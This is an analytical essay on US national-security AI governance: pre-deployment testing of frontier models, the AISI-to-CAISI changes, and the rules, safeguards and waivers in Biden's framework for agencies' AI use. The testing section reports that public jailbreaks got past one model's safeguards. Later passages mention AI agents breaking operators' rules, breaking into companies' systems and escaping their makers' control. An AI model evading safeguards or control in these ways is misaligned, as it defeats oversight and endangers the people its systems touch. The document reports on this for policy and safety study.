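On the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most humans had achieved. The apprentice score for o1 comes from the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Their shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%.

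On the US hacking test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, and the next-best model solved 14. The challenges came from professional competitions. o1 had ten attempts at each and passed if at least one succeeded, which suits hacking because an attacker can usually keep trying. When the testers averaged over single attempts instead, o1's lead shrank from ten percentage points to five.

The small number of tasks also makes the scores imprecise. By the institutes' method, a score of 35% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40), or 7.5 percentage points. Sonnet's deficit of 2.5 points, or one challenge, therefore means little. The result for o1 is more convincing because o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

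Comparing scores across the two rounds is even riskier. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning test in the first round, but the best score among the second round's comparison models, which included the upgraded Sonnet, was 49%. Either the set-up had changed or scores vary a lot between runs. A government would need more consistent scores to decide whether a model had crossed a danger line.

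The British hacking tests also included few difficult tasks. The UK institute graded the tasks by the skill they required, from that of a technical non-expert to that of a well-resourced state. Only two tasks reached the level of a human expert, and none reached that of a state hacking team. The results could show Washington that a model helped beginners, but not whether it would help a foreign intelligence service.

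For biology, AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. Without extra tools, Sonnet and o1 both scored below human experts in every category except reading tables in research papers. With software for analysing genetic sequences, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and proteins, and o1 came close to them. When AISI rewrote some questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself, its scores mostly fell, which suggests it had got some of the original answers by elimination.

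These tests did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology translated into real-world risk. It wanted studies in which people carry out laboratory work with and without a model's help, which take far longer than testing a model on a set of questions.

The clearest finding was that Sonnet's safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse harmful requests, could be bypassed. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around such refusals, worked in most cases when AISI tried them. The British team also routinely got past the safeguards. The institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness and that companies have further defences, such as monitoring accounts.

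The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before the models' release, but published them four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. In the reports, they warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. The warning was fair, given the institutes' limited access and narrow range of tests. But the memorandum did not assign that judgement to any other part of the government, so it stayed with the companies. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

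Neither published test covered the risks to civil rights that Biden had asked AISI to consider where appropriate. AISI also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with its British and Singaporean counterparts in a trial within the international network of safety institutes. The model was already public, and NIST described the aim as learning how to run tests jointly.

### The TRAINS taskforce, draft guidance and benchmarks

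In November 2024 the Commerce Department created a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), chaired by AISI, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The memorandum had not asked for such a body by name, but it divided the work among agencies, and its orders would have been hard to carry out without a place for them to meet.

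In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, read the records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Health and homeland security experts helped with the biology. AISI needed this help because a standards agency does not normally employ many people who know how foreign hackers work, and borrowing them is quicker than hiring them.

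AISI had begun writing guidance before the memorandum, and in July 2024 it published a first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use foundation model" was the term in Executive Order 14110 for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The draft advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk, and release it only once they had the risk under control. It also advised them to watch for misuse after release and tell the public what they were doing about it.

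A second draft followed in January 2025, days before Trump took office, with added advice on cyber, chemical and biological risks. It matched much of what Biden had ordered but was not final. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, but the order to issue guidance by April remained in force because it was in the memorandum.

In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced that it would develop new benchmarks with AISI, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could choose to test their models once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries.

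The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in 2026, long after the deadline. AISI could still have met the deadline by recommending existing benchmarks. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly and usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, a protection that the public hacking challenges of 2024 lacked.

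### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, almost the same role that Biden had given AISI.

The subject matter of CAISI's tests narrowed, however. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described them as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while Biden's list had also included autonomy and civil rights. NSM-25 was still in force, so CAISI worked for a year under two sets of instructions and in practice followed the newer one.

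The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 further directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for security risks, to examine models from rival countries, and to help expand the government's set of security tests. It also directed NIST to add AI to the standard procedures for responding to cyber incidents.

NIST acted on that last task in autumn 2026. It issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. AISI's successor wrote the practices with the National Security Agency and CISA, two of the agencies that had helped test o1.

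CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The terms were in some ways better than those of 2024. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so testers could measure what a model could do without first having to bypass those safeguards. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies gave feedback through TRAINS, which had continued under the new president. CAISI had far more access to models than the two tests Biden ordered would have required.

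### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Four weeks later Trump gave the most sensitive part of this work to other agencies. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, he gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a new process for testing models' hacking abilities. It had two parts:

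1. **A classified benchmark.** The departments had to create secret tests of a model's cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
2. **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

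The partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure. A bank with early access could use a model to find and fix weaknesses in its software before criminals had the same tool.

Under Biden's charter, AISI led the unclassified tests while the National Security Agency (NSA) ran classified ones. Trump's order has the NSA decide which models matter, requires the departments only to consult NIST, and does not mention CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's existing ones, which would be sensible because CAISI had the agreements with developers and experience testing their models.

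Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models. That is an overstatement, given CAISI's agreements of the previous month. The order did change who was in charge. It dealt only with hacking and left out the biological, chemical and autonomy risks in Biden's charter.

A good argument for the National Security Agency's larger role is that it knows more about hacking than any standards agency, and that a secret benchmark is harder for developers to train for. But outsiders cannot check classified tests. A researcher could repeat AISI's 2024 hacking test on the same 40 public challenges and dispute the result, but nobody outside the government and its chosen partners can do this with a classified threshold.

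The voluntary framework has been just as hard to examine. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had finished the framework, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published it by 10 September.

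AISI's original charter ended when Trump's replacement memorandum cancelled NSM-25, three days after he signed the order. AISI's successor continued to operate, and in autumn 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that officials had hired and fired one director of the centre within days in April, and that the next had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

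### Voluntary testing and a charter without a statute

The obvious objection to Biden's design is that a company could refuse to take part. The Associated Press compared AI with cars. The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. AISI could test a model only if the developer provided it, and it had no power to set mandatory standards. A developer that expected a bad result could withhold its model, hand it over too late for a thorough test, or release it regardless of what the testers found.

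Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that companies cooperated. Five of the leading American developers signed agreements, and several handed over unreleased models with their safeguards removed. OpenAI wrote that its work with the American and British institutes had improved security, citing examples such as joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. It later asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Cooperation may also produce better tests than compulsion would, because testers need help from a company's engineers, and a company under legal threat might offer only the minimum.

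More than 40 evaluations show that companies would let the government examine their models, but not that a company would delay a profitable model because the government objected to the results. Developers' incentives may also change. A company with a comfortable lead can easily accept a two-week delay for testing, but accepting one is much harder when a rival is about to launch.

The Associated Press also reported that in September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration did not say how it would monitor them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted testing by independent firms, but the companies can limit what those firms see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing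 still had if companies also arranged their own tests.

The lack of a statute did the AI Safety Institute (AISI) more damage than the lack of power to compel companies. The companies mostly kept their side of the arrangement, but the government changed the institute's name twice, narrowed its subject, and gave another agency the leading role in cyber testing, all without needing a vote in Congress. Biden had never required AISI to publish anything, so ending publication did not break the charter.

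Limited funding was another weakness. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the United States has far more frontier developers to test.

Some people think the centre's closer ties to the White House could bring it more attention and perhaps more funding. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that officials should explain such important decisions in public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise called for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

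Congress could address much of this criticism while keeping testing voluntary for companies. A law could give the centre a fixed budget, protect its director from dismissal without cause, and require it to publish an unclassified summary of each test within a set time. A president who wanted to silence the testers would then have to get the law changed.

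## Which uses of AI the framework banned or restricted

The companion *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* governed how security agencies could use AI, while the AI Safety Institute tested the capabilities of companies' models. The framework contained nine prohibitions, most with exceptions or conditions, and a separate list of sensitive uses that agencies could pursue only with safeguards.

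### Scope and categories

The framework applied to any AI that an agency used as a component of a national security system, not only to frontier models. It covered AI already in use as well as new AI, so it included both a ten-year-old program that matches faces and a new chatbot that summarises intercepted messages. Where only part of a system relied on AI, the rules covered only that part. In a border database, for example, they applied to the tool that compares a traveller's face with stored photographs, but not to the storage of passport numbers.

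The framework exempted several activities, including most research, the evaluation of products that an agency might buy, and the controlled tests it required. These exemptions were reasonable because an agency cannot check a tool without running it. The exemption for evaluating products ended once the agency used the tool in its operations, so an office could not keep a watchlist tool on trial indefinitely while acting on its results.

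Officials had to place each use in one of four categories:

| Category | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The agency's purpose is on the list of nine | No use |
| High-impact | The output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks | Minimum safeguards |
| Affecting federal personnel | The output is a significant basis for a decision with legal or similar effects on staff | Minimum safeguards, plus extra ones for staff |
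| All others | None of the above | Safeguards encouraged but optional |

An AI system's category depended on how an agency used it. An agency could let a language model draft meeting agendas without special safeguards. The personnel rules applied if it used the same model to rank staff for promotion, and the high-impact rules applied if it used the model to flag suspected terrorists. It could not let the model make the final decision on an asylum claim. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) pointed out that an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive safeguards for personnel and high-impact uses but could not waive a prohibition.

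### The nine prohibitions

A general rule came before the list. Agencies had to refrain from using AI in ways that broke domestic or international law, or that posed "unacceptable levels of risk". On the day of the release, PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* reported that the framework would prohibit any application that violated constitutionally protected civil rights. That was true of the general rule, but such uses were already illegal. The specific prohibitions were narrower:

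| Agencies could not use AI to | Qualifying words |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights, such as free expression and assembly | "based solely on" those rights |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" |
| Disadvantage people for their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | "unlawfully" |
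| Detect or infer a person's emotions from data about them | "except for a lawful and justified reason" |
| Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics | "relying solely on biometrics data" |
| Estimate civilian casualties and damage before an attack | "without" rigorous testing and trained oversight |
| Decide a person's immigration status, including asylum, or entry to the United States | "final determination" |
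| Issue intelligence reports that rest on AI output alone | "without sufficient warnings" |
| Remove the human from steps in a presidential decision on nuclear weapons | "critical to informing and executing" the decision |

All nine bans applied only when an agency acted "with the intent or purpose" of doing what they prohibited. If a screening tool wrongly flagged more people from one ethnic group because of skewed training data, the ban on discrimination would not apply, because the agency had not intended this. The agency would instead have to correct the bias under the high-impact safeguards.

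The bans on discrimination and on burdening speech used the word "unlawfully", so they covered only conduct that was already illegal. The bans may have helped officials who didn't know discrimination law, but they gave the public no new protection.

The framework banned the use of AI to detect a person's emotions, except for a "lawful and justified reason". It did not define what made a reason "justified" and gave only one example, supporting the health of government staff who consent. A program that looks for signs of depression in volunteers from an air crew would qualify. But because the exception was not limited to that example, a border agency could argue that catching smugglers also justified software that looks for nervousness in travellers' voices.

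The ban on inferring personal traits covered only inferences made from biometric data alone, such as images of faces or recordings of voices. An agency could not use just a photograph to infer that someone was Muslim, but it could combine the photograph with phone records that placed the person near a mosque every Friday, even though this would probably be more accurate and so more intrusive.

The framework banned AI from making the final decision in immigration cases, but AI could still read an asylum application, score its credibility and recommend a refusal to an officer. An officer with 60 files to finish in a day might accept almost every recommendation. The framework's rules for high-impact uses addressed this risk by requiring agencies to train staff not to rely too much on AI.

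Liang read the rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports as conditional permissions, which is the better description. Before a strike, an agency could use AI to count the people in a building from drone video if it had rigorously tested the system for that use and made trained staff responsible for the estimate. A system that had passed tests only on farmhouses would not have qualified for use in a crowded city. However, the framework set no maximum error rate, so each agency decided how accurate a count had to be.

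The rule on reports was still in force in the spring of 2026, when a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo and the analyst used AI again to write up the answer. If the report rested on the chatbot's answer alone, it had to include a warning that made this clear to readers. But the chatbot had drawn on real intercepts, so the analyst could have argued that the report did not rest "solely" on AI. A rule that applied whenever nobody had checked the AI's answer against the original intercepts would have been harder to avoid.

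### Nuclear weapons decisions

The nuclear rule was one of the framework's few blanket bans, according to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon*, and it restated existing policy. The Biden administration had promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework's rule is almost identical to that pledge, which is quoted in Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, but it omits the word "all".

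Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon can engage a target only after an operator has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, which otherwise goes ahead. The framework covered both the firing of weapons and the gathering of information, but the 2012 definition fits the firing of weapons better.

The word "informing" extended the rule to the warnings that a president receives before deciding. If satellites detected heat that might come from missiles, an AI system that sent an alert straight to the president would have broken the rule. A system whose alerts an officer had to confirm would probably have complied, even if the officer had two minutes and no other source of information. It is less clear what the rule required of software that discards faint readings before any officer sees them, because the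 framework did not define which actions were "critical". The Arms Control Association noted that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions either. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, did affirm the general principle in November 2024.

Congress adopted a narrower version in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. It declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but it did not address the use of AI to inform those decisions. The policy never depended on the framework and outlasted it. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's nuclear decisions and for carrying them out.

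A firmer ban may still come from Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* reported that Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran and that it had not advanced since.

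### The high-impact list

Most sensitive uses were legal under the framework but required safeguards, such as a risk assessment and realistic testing. The drafters listed seven activities that they presumed to be high-impact:

- Tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action.
- Classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, freedom, job, immigration status or rights.
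- Determining someone's immigration status or entry to the United States.
- Any activity on the Office of Management and Budget's own list of sensitive uses, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) or concerned immigration. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security, gave face recognition and the monitoring of social media as examples.
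- Designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and devices that might unintentionally lend themselves to use as weapons.
- Deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, if the software might behave unexpectedly, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure.
- Producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

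The presumption applied if AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of one of these activities. This test was easier to meet than the general definition, which required the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision. For example, if an analyst weighed an AI risk score with four other factors when deciding whether to put someone on a watchlist, the agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis. The presumption would still apply if the score often decided close cases, because it would then significantly influence the outcome. The high-impact rules set no procedure for rebutting the presumption.

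Agencies also had to review every other existing or planned use against the general definition of high-impact AI. This mattered most for choosing military targets, which was not on the list. Targeting software like Maven's could qualify because a mistake can kill people. But the definition required the software to be a principal basis for the decision, and a commander who also consulted drone video and human sources might say it was not. If target selection had been on the list, significantly influencing the decision would have been enough for the software to count as high-impact.

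People outside the United States also had less protection. An agency that searched recorded street video for a face in Chicago was presumed to be making a high-impact use of AI. The presumption did not cover the same search for an Egyptian in Cairo, unless the search concerned immigration or fitted another item on the list. Without the presumption, the agency had to decide under the general definition whether the search created significant risks to human rights.

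### Federal staff and departments' own lists

The rules on federal personnel protected soldiers, civilian employees and people with a job offer from an agency. The framework presumed that AI affected personnel if it controlled or significantly influenced hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance ratings or medical diagnoses. This presumption did not quite match the definition of personnel, because a program that rejects applications before anyone receives an offer influences hiring but affects people who do not count as personnel.

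Department heads had to add categories to any of the lists "as needed" for their own work. They had to send the lists to the National Security Adviser and publish their additions, although they could put sensitive ones in a classified annex. The framework gave them no power to remove a category.

The Department of Homeland Security set its own prohibitions in Directive 139-08 of January 2025, which covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. The directive bans relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of government benefits. The framework's nine prohibitions did not mention these decisions.

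In September 2026, three months after Trump cancelled the framework, the department changed the directive to let its Chief AI Officer grant waivers even for prohibited uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported that waivers must still comply with the law and government-wide policy. If the framework had still been in force, that condition would have prevented the officer from waiving its nine prohibitions.

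### Autonomous weapons

The framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09, and any successor to it. The directive, revised in 2023, restricts autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them, and the US military already has some, such as computer-controlled defences against aircraft and missiles. Breaking Defense observed that the memorandum and the framework therefore placed no significant new limits on the weapons that most worry arms control activists.

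The framework therefore applied to AI that informs an attack, such as a program that recommends a building for a pilot to bomb. AI that is part of a weapon, such as software that lets a drone search an area and attack a vehicle it has selected, fell under the directive instead. The framework's safeguards, including its rules on risk assessments, did not cover this second use, although it involves less human control.

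The directive has its own review process and requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association. It clearly covers an operator who approves each target, but it might also cover one who approves a search area an hour before the attack. The Senate committee's stalled bill would make the standard more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses.

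One advantage of leaving weapons to a separate directive was that Trump did not cancel the weapons policy when he cancelled NSM-25. Instead, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* that the new version was still not public in late September.

### How "solely" worked in practice

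Patel and the American Civil Liberties Union's Patrick Toomey both thought the prohibitions were too narrow, and their main example was the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights. Patel argued in Just Security that agencies can typically cite a reason other than speech for targeting someone. Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long avoided similar restrictions by citing an additional purpose, "however vague or unfounded".

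Suppose an intelligence office wants to use AI to read the social media posts of people organising a march against a new immigration policy. The software would identify the organisers, map their contacts and alert the office when they plan another event. The office would run it on a national security system, so the framework would apply.

In one version of the case, the only reason in the office's file for tracking these people is that they organise protests against the government. The framework prohibits tracking people solely for exercising their rights to speech and assembly, and the Chief AI Officer cannot waive this prohibition.

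In another version, the office also records in the file that someone broke a window at a federal building during an earlier march, and that it wants to prevent further damage. The software, the people and the posts are the same, but the office now has a second reason for the tracking, so it is no longer based "solely" on protected activity. The framework did not require the second reason to be strong or to apply to each person tracked, so an organiser who was in another city when the window broke could still end up in the database.

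The Constitution and some other rules would still apply to the office. Its social media monitoring is presumed to be high-impact because such monitoring was on the budget office's list and takes place in the United States. The office would therefore have to assess the risks, test the software and train its staff, unless it obtained a waiver. But the added sentence would have replaced a ban with procedures that the agency itself carried out.

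The ban needed some qualification. If a person posts a plan to burn down a courthouse, the post is speech, and a ban on any tracking connected with speech might prevent the police from investigating it. But the framework could have required specific evidence that the person was planning violence or another crime. The office could then have investigated the person who posted the plan, but not everyone who went on the march.

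### Whether the list was worth having

*National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, an expert markup of the memorandum from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, also describes some of the prohibitions as narrowly drafted. Toomey and Patel both took part in the markup, so it is not independent support for their criticism. Their criticism rests on the memorandum's text, though, and the protest case supports it. During the drafting, their organisations had asked for bans or tight limits on mass surveillance and the selection of targets, but the nine prohibitions did not mention either use by name.

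Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House science official, was more hopeful. He had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made an exception for national security. By comparison, he found even the idea of prohibited uses encouraging, and was glad they included emotion detection. He acknowledged the list had caveats, but wrote in Just Security that the framework was more promising than the memorandum, whose own exceptions might prove to be "real edge cases" or large loopholes.

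His case for the list is strongest where the prohibitions went beyond existing law. The bans on tracking people solely for exercising their rights and on guessing a person's religion from a photograph did not contain the word "unlawfully", so an agency could not defend either practice by saying that no court had ruled against it. Toomey and Patel were right that an agency could easily get around the tracking ban by giving another reason, but it at least had to record that reason, and an inspector might later reject it.

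Brandon Pugh had the opposite worry, that the United States would accept limits China would not. He did not name a prohibition that would put American forces at a disadvantage, and it is hard to find one. The military gains nothing from using AI to burden the right to a lawyer, and little from using it to guess a soldier's religion from a photograph. The casualty rule could slow a strike, but mostly by requiring tests that would also show whether the system worked. Pugh's concern fits the high-impact safeguards better, since they applied to many more uses and took time to complete. The Deputies Committee could already conduct the continuous review he wanted.

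Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on emerging technology, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum balanced clear limits with rapid adoption. His Pentagon experience made him better placed to judge whether the department could work within the rules than whether the rules protected protesters.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, objected that Trump's replacement memorandum contained no comparable framework. The White House instead barred "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" in general terms and left detailed rules to a later policy. Under that wording alone, the office in the protest case could track the organisers for their speech, even without the broken window, if it had authorisation and no law forbade it.

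## Safeguards, waivers and oversight inside the agencies

An agency could use AI for a purpose on the framework's high-impact list only if it followed minimum safeguards. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following them for both existing and new tools.

Suppose an intelligence office wants an AI tool to help decide whom to put on a terrorism watchlist. The tool reads the visa files, travel records and known contacts of a million foreign applicants a year. It gives each person a risk score and flags the highest scores for an analyst. The framework presumed that classifying people as suspected terrorists was a high-impact use, so the office would have to apply the safeguards or get a waiver.

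### A watchlist tool under the minimum safeguards

The office starts with a risk and impact assessment. Under the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, it has to identify the tool's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks. It should also show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, such as hiring more analysts or searching for known phone numbers, and record how the tool might fail. If the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the office should not use the tool.

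That comparison is difficult because terrorists are rare. Suppose 100 of the million applicants are real threats, and the tool catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The company selling the tool could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but analysts would receive 10,089 flags, of which 9,999 would be false and only 90, or 0.9%, correct.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the office does with a flag. Wrong flags mostly waste time if an analyst checks the original records before listing anyone, but if a flag leads straight to a refused visa, the office harms almost 10,000 people to find 90. The framework gave no method for weighing the benefits against the risks, and the agency that wanted the tool made the judgement.

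The office also has to document, as far as practicable, where the tool's data came from, whether the source is reliable, whether the data cover the cases the tool will handle, and how the office will measure and limit errors. A watchlist tool probably learns from past listings, so if analysts listed people by mistake, it may repeat the error. If the supplier keeps its training data secret, the office has to obtain an adequate description instead. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security, welcomed the data check as an addition to the budget office's rules for ordinary agencies.

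The office then tests the tool in realistic conditions, which for visa files means misspelt names and missing birth dates. The framework encouraged agencies to end testing with a pilot or limited release. A trial on 50,000 applications would measure false alarms well, but it would contain only about five real threats, too few to estimate what share the tool misses.

Someone who did not help develop the tool also had to evaluate it for its planned use. This requirement applied only "to the extent practicable" and the reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, which weakened the safeguard.

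The office also has to look for gaps in error rates between groups and reduce whatever might cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Suppose that citizens of one country make up a tenth of the applicants but receive 3,000 of the 9,999 wrong flags. Their error rate is about 3%, compared with less than 0.8% for everyone else. The framework did not specify how large a gap was acceptable.

Analysts need training in the tool's limits and likely failures, and the office must guard against "automation bias", the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily. An analyst who finds that 99 flags in 100 are wrong may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the one that is right. The office must make clear who is accountable for decisions and have a way to refer the riskiest uses to senior leaders.

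After launch, the office has to keep testing the tool and reviewing whether it is still needed. For example, if a war diverts ordinary travellers onto a route that smugglers used to favour, a pattern that once justified suspicion may now fit thousands of refugees.

### How the same tool could get a waiver

The office could skip some or all of these safeguards if it obtained a waiver. The rule worked as follows:

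- Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver, and the officer could not delegate the power. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials".
- A waiver covered one or more safeguards for a specific AI application or component. The officer had to determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the safeguard would do one of three things: increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations; or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.
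- A waiver lasted for at most one year, but the officer could renew it. The officer had to review all waivers annually, reassess any waiver if conditions changed significantly, and could revoke one at any time.
- On granting or revoking a waiver, the officer had to tell the agency's leadership immediately, and the department head and the National Security Adviser within three days. The report had to give the scope, justification and supporting evidence.
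- The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads, as appropriate, had to publish an unclassified report each year with the total number of waivers and the number still active.

The first ground covers cases where a safeguard would do harm. To test the watchlist tool for religious bias, for instance, the office might have to record every applicant's religion, creating a sensitive database it would not otherwise hold. The third ground is narrow as written, because "exceptionally grave damage" is the government's standard for classifying information as top secret.

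The second ground is much looser. If the office wanted the tool running within a week of a bombing, but realistic testing and an outside evaluation would take four months, the Chief AI Officer could waive them by writing that the delay would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The National Security Adviser would hear of the waiver within three days, but the tool could already be running, because the framework did not require anyone else's approval. If nobody had done the tests a year later, the officer could renew the waiver, and the framework set no limit on renewals.

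In the letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil society groups requested two limits on waivers, a test of strict necessity and a time limit. The framework included only the time limit, which an agency could extend. In the memorandum, the White House (2024) told agencies to balance the safeguards against their need to use AI for critical missions. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, concluded that the executive branch was "not tying its hands".

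Still, a senior official had to sign each waiver personally, record the reasons where a successor could read them, and defend them to the White House within days. These requirements would discourage an office from seeking a waiver just to avoid tedious testing, but they would do less to stop a Chief AI Officer whose superiors wanted the tool.

### The officials who did the checking

Each covered agency had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI Governance Board if it had not already done so. The board included senior officials responsible for privacy, law, cybersecurity, budgets and the agency's main mission. The Chief AI Officer, or someone the officer chose, chaired the board.

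The Chief AI Officer had to enforce the safeguards and also promote AI and remove barriers to its use. In the watchlist case, the same person could therefore recommend the tool, conduct the independent evaluation, chair the board that received the results, and waive any safeguard the office had not met. An agency could divide these jobs among several people, but the framework did not require it to. A privacy official sat on the board but could not veto its decisions.

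Privacy and civil liberties officers did most of the remaining oversight. Large security agencies already had these officers under a 2007 law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The framework gave them a list of tasks to consider, including assessing incidents of misuse and making sure the agency could investigate complaints about its AI. They reported directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy, so they had access to senior leaders but also depended on them.

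Agencies also had to update their whistleblower protections where appropriate, so that staff could report AI that improperly harmed privacy, civil liberties or safety. For example, if an analyst noticed that the watchlist tool was flagging people mainly because they prayed at a particular mosque, the analyst could report this to the oversight officials, confidentially where appropriate. The framework added no new route to Congress or the courts.

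These arrangements produced a good deal of paper, most of which stayed inside the government:

| Record | Who had to receive it | What the public could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of a tool | AI Governance Board | Nothing |
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, with their risks | National Security Adviser | Nothing |
| Reasons for each waiver | Agency leadership, department head, National Security Adviser | Whatever privacy officers could include in their reports |
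| Yearly number of waivers | The public | Totals only |
| Privacy officers' yearly report on AI oversight | Head of the agency | As much as secrecy and the law allowed |

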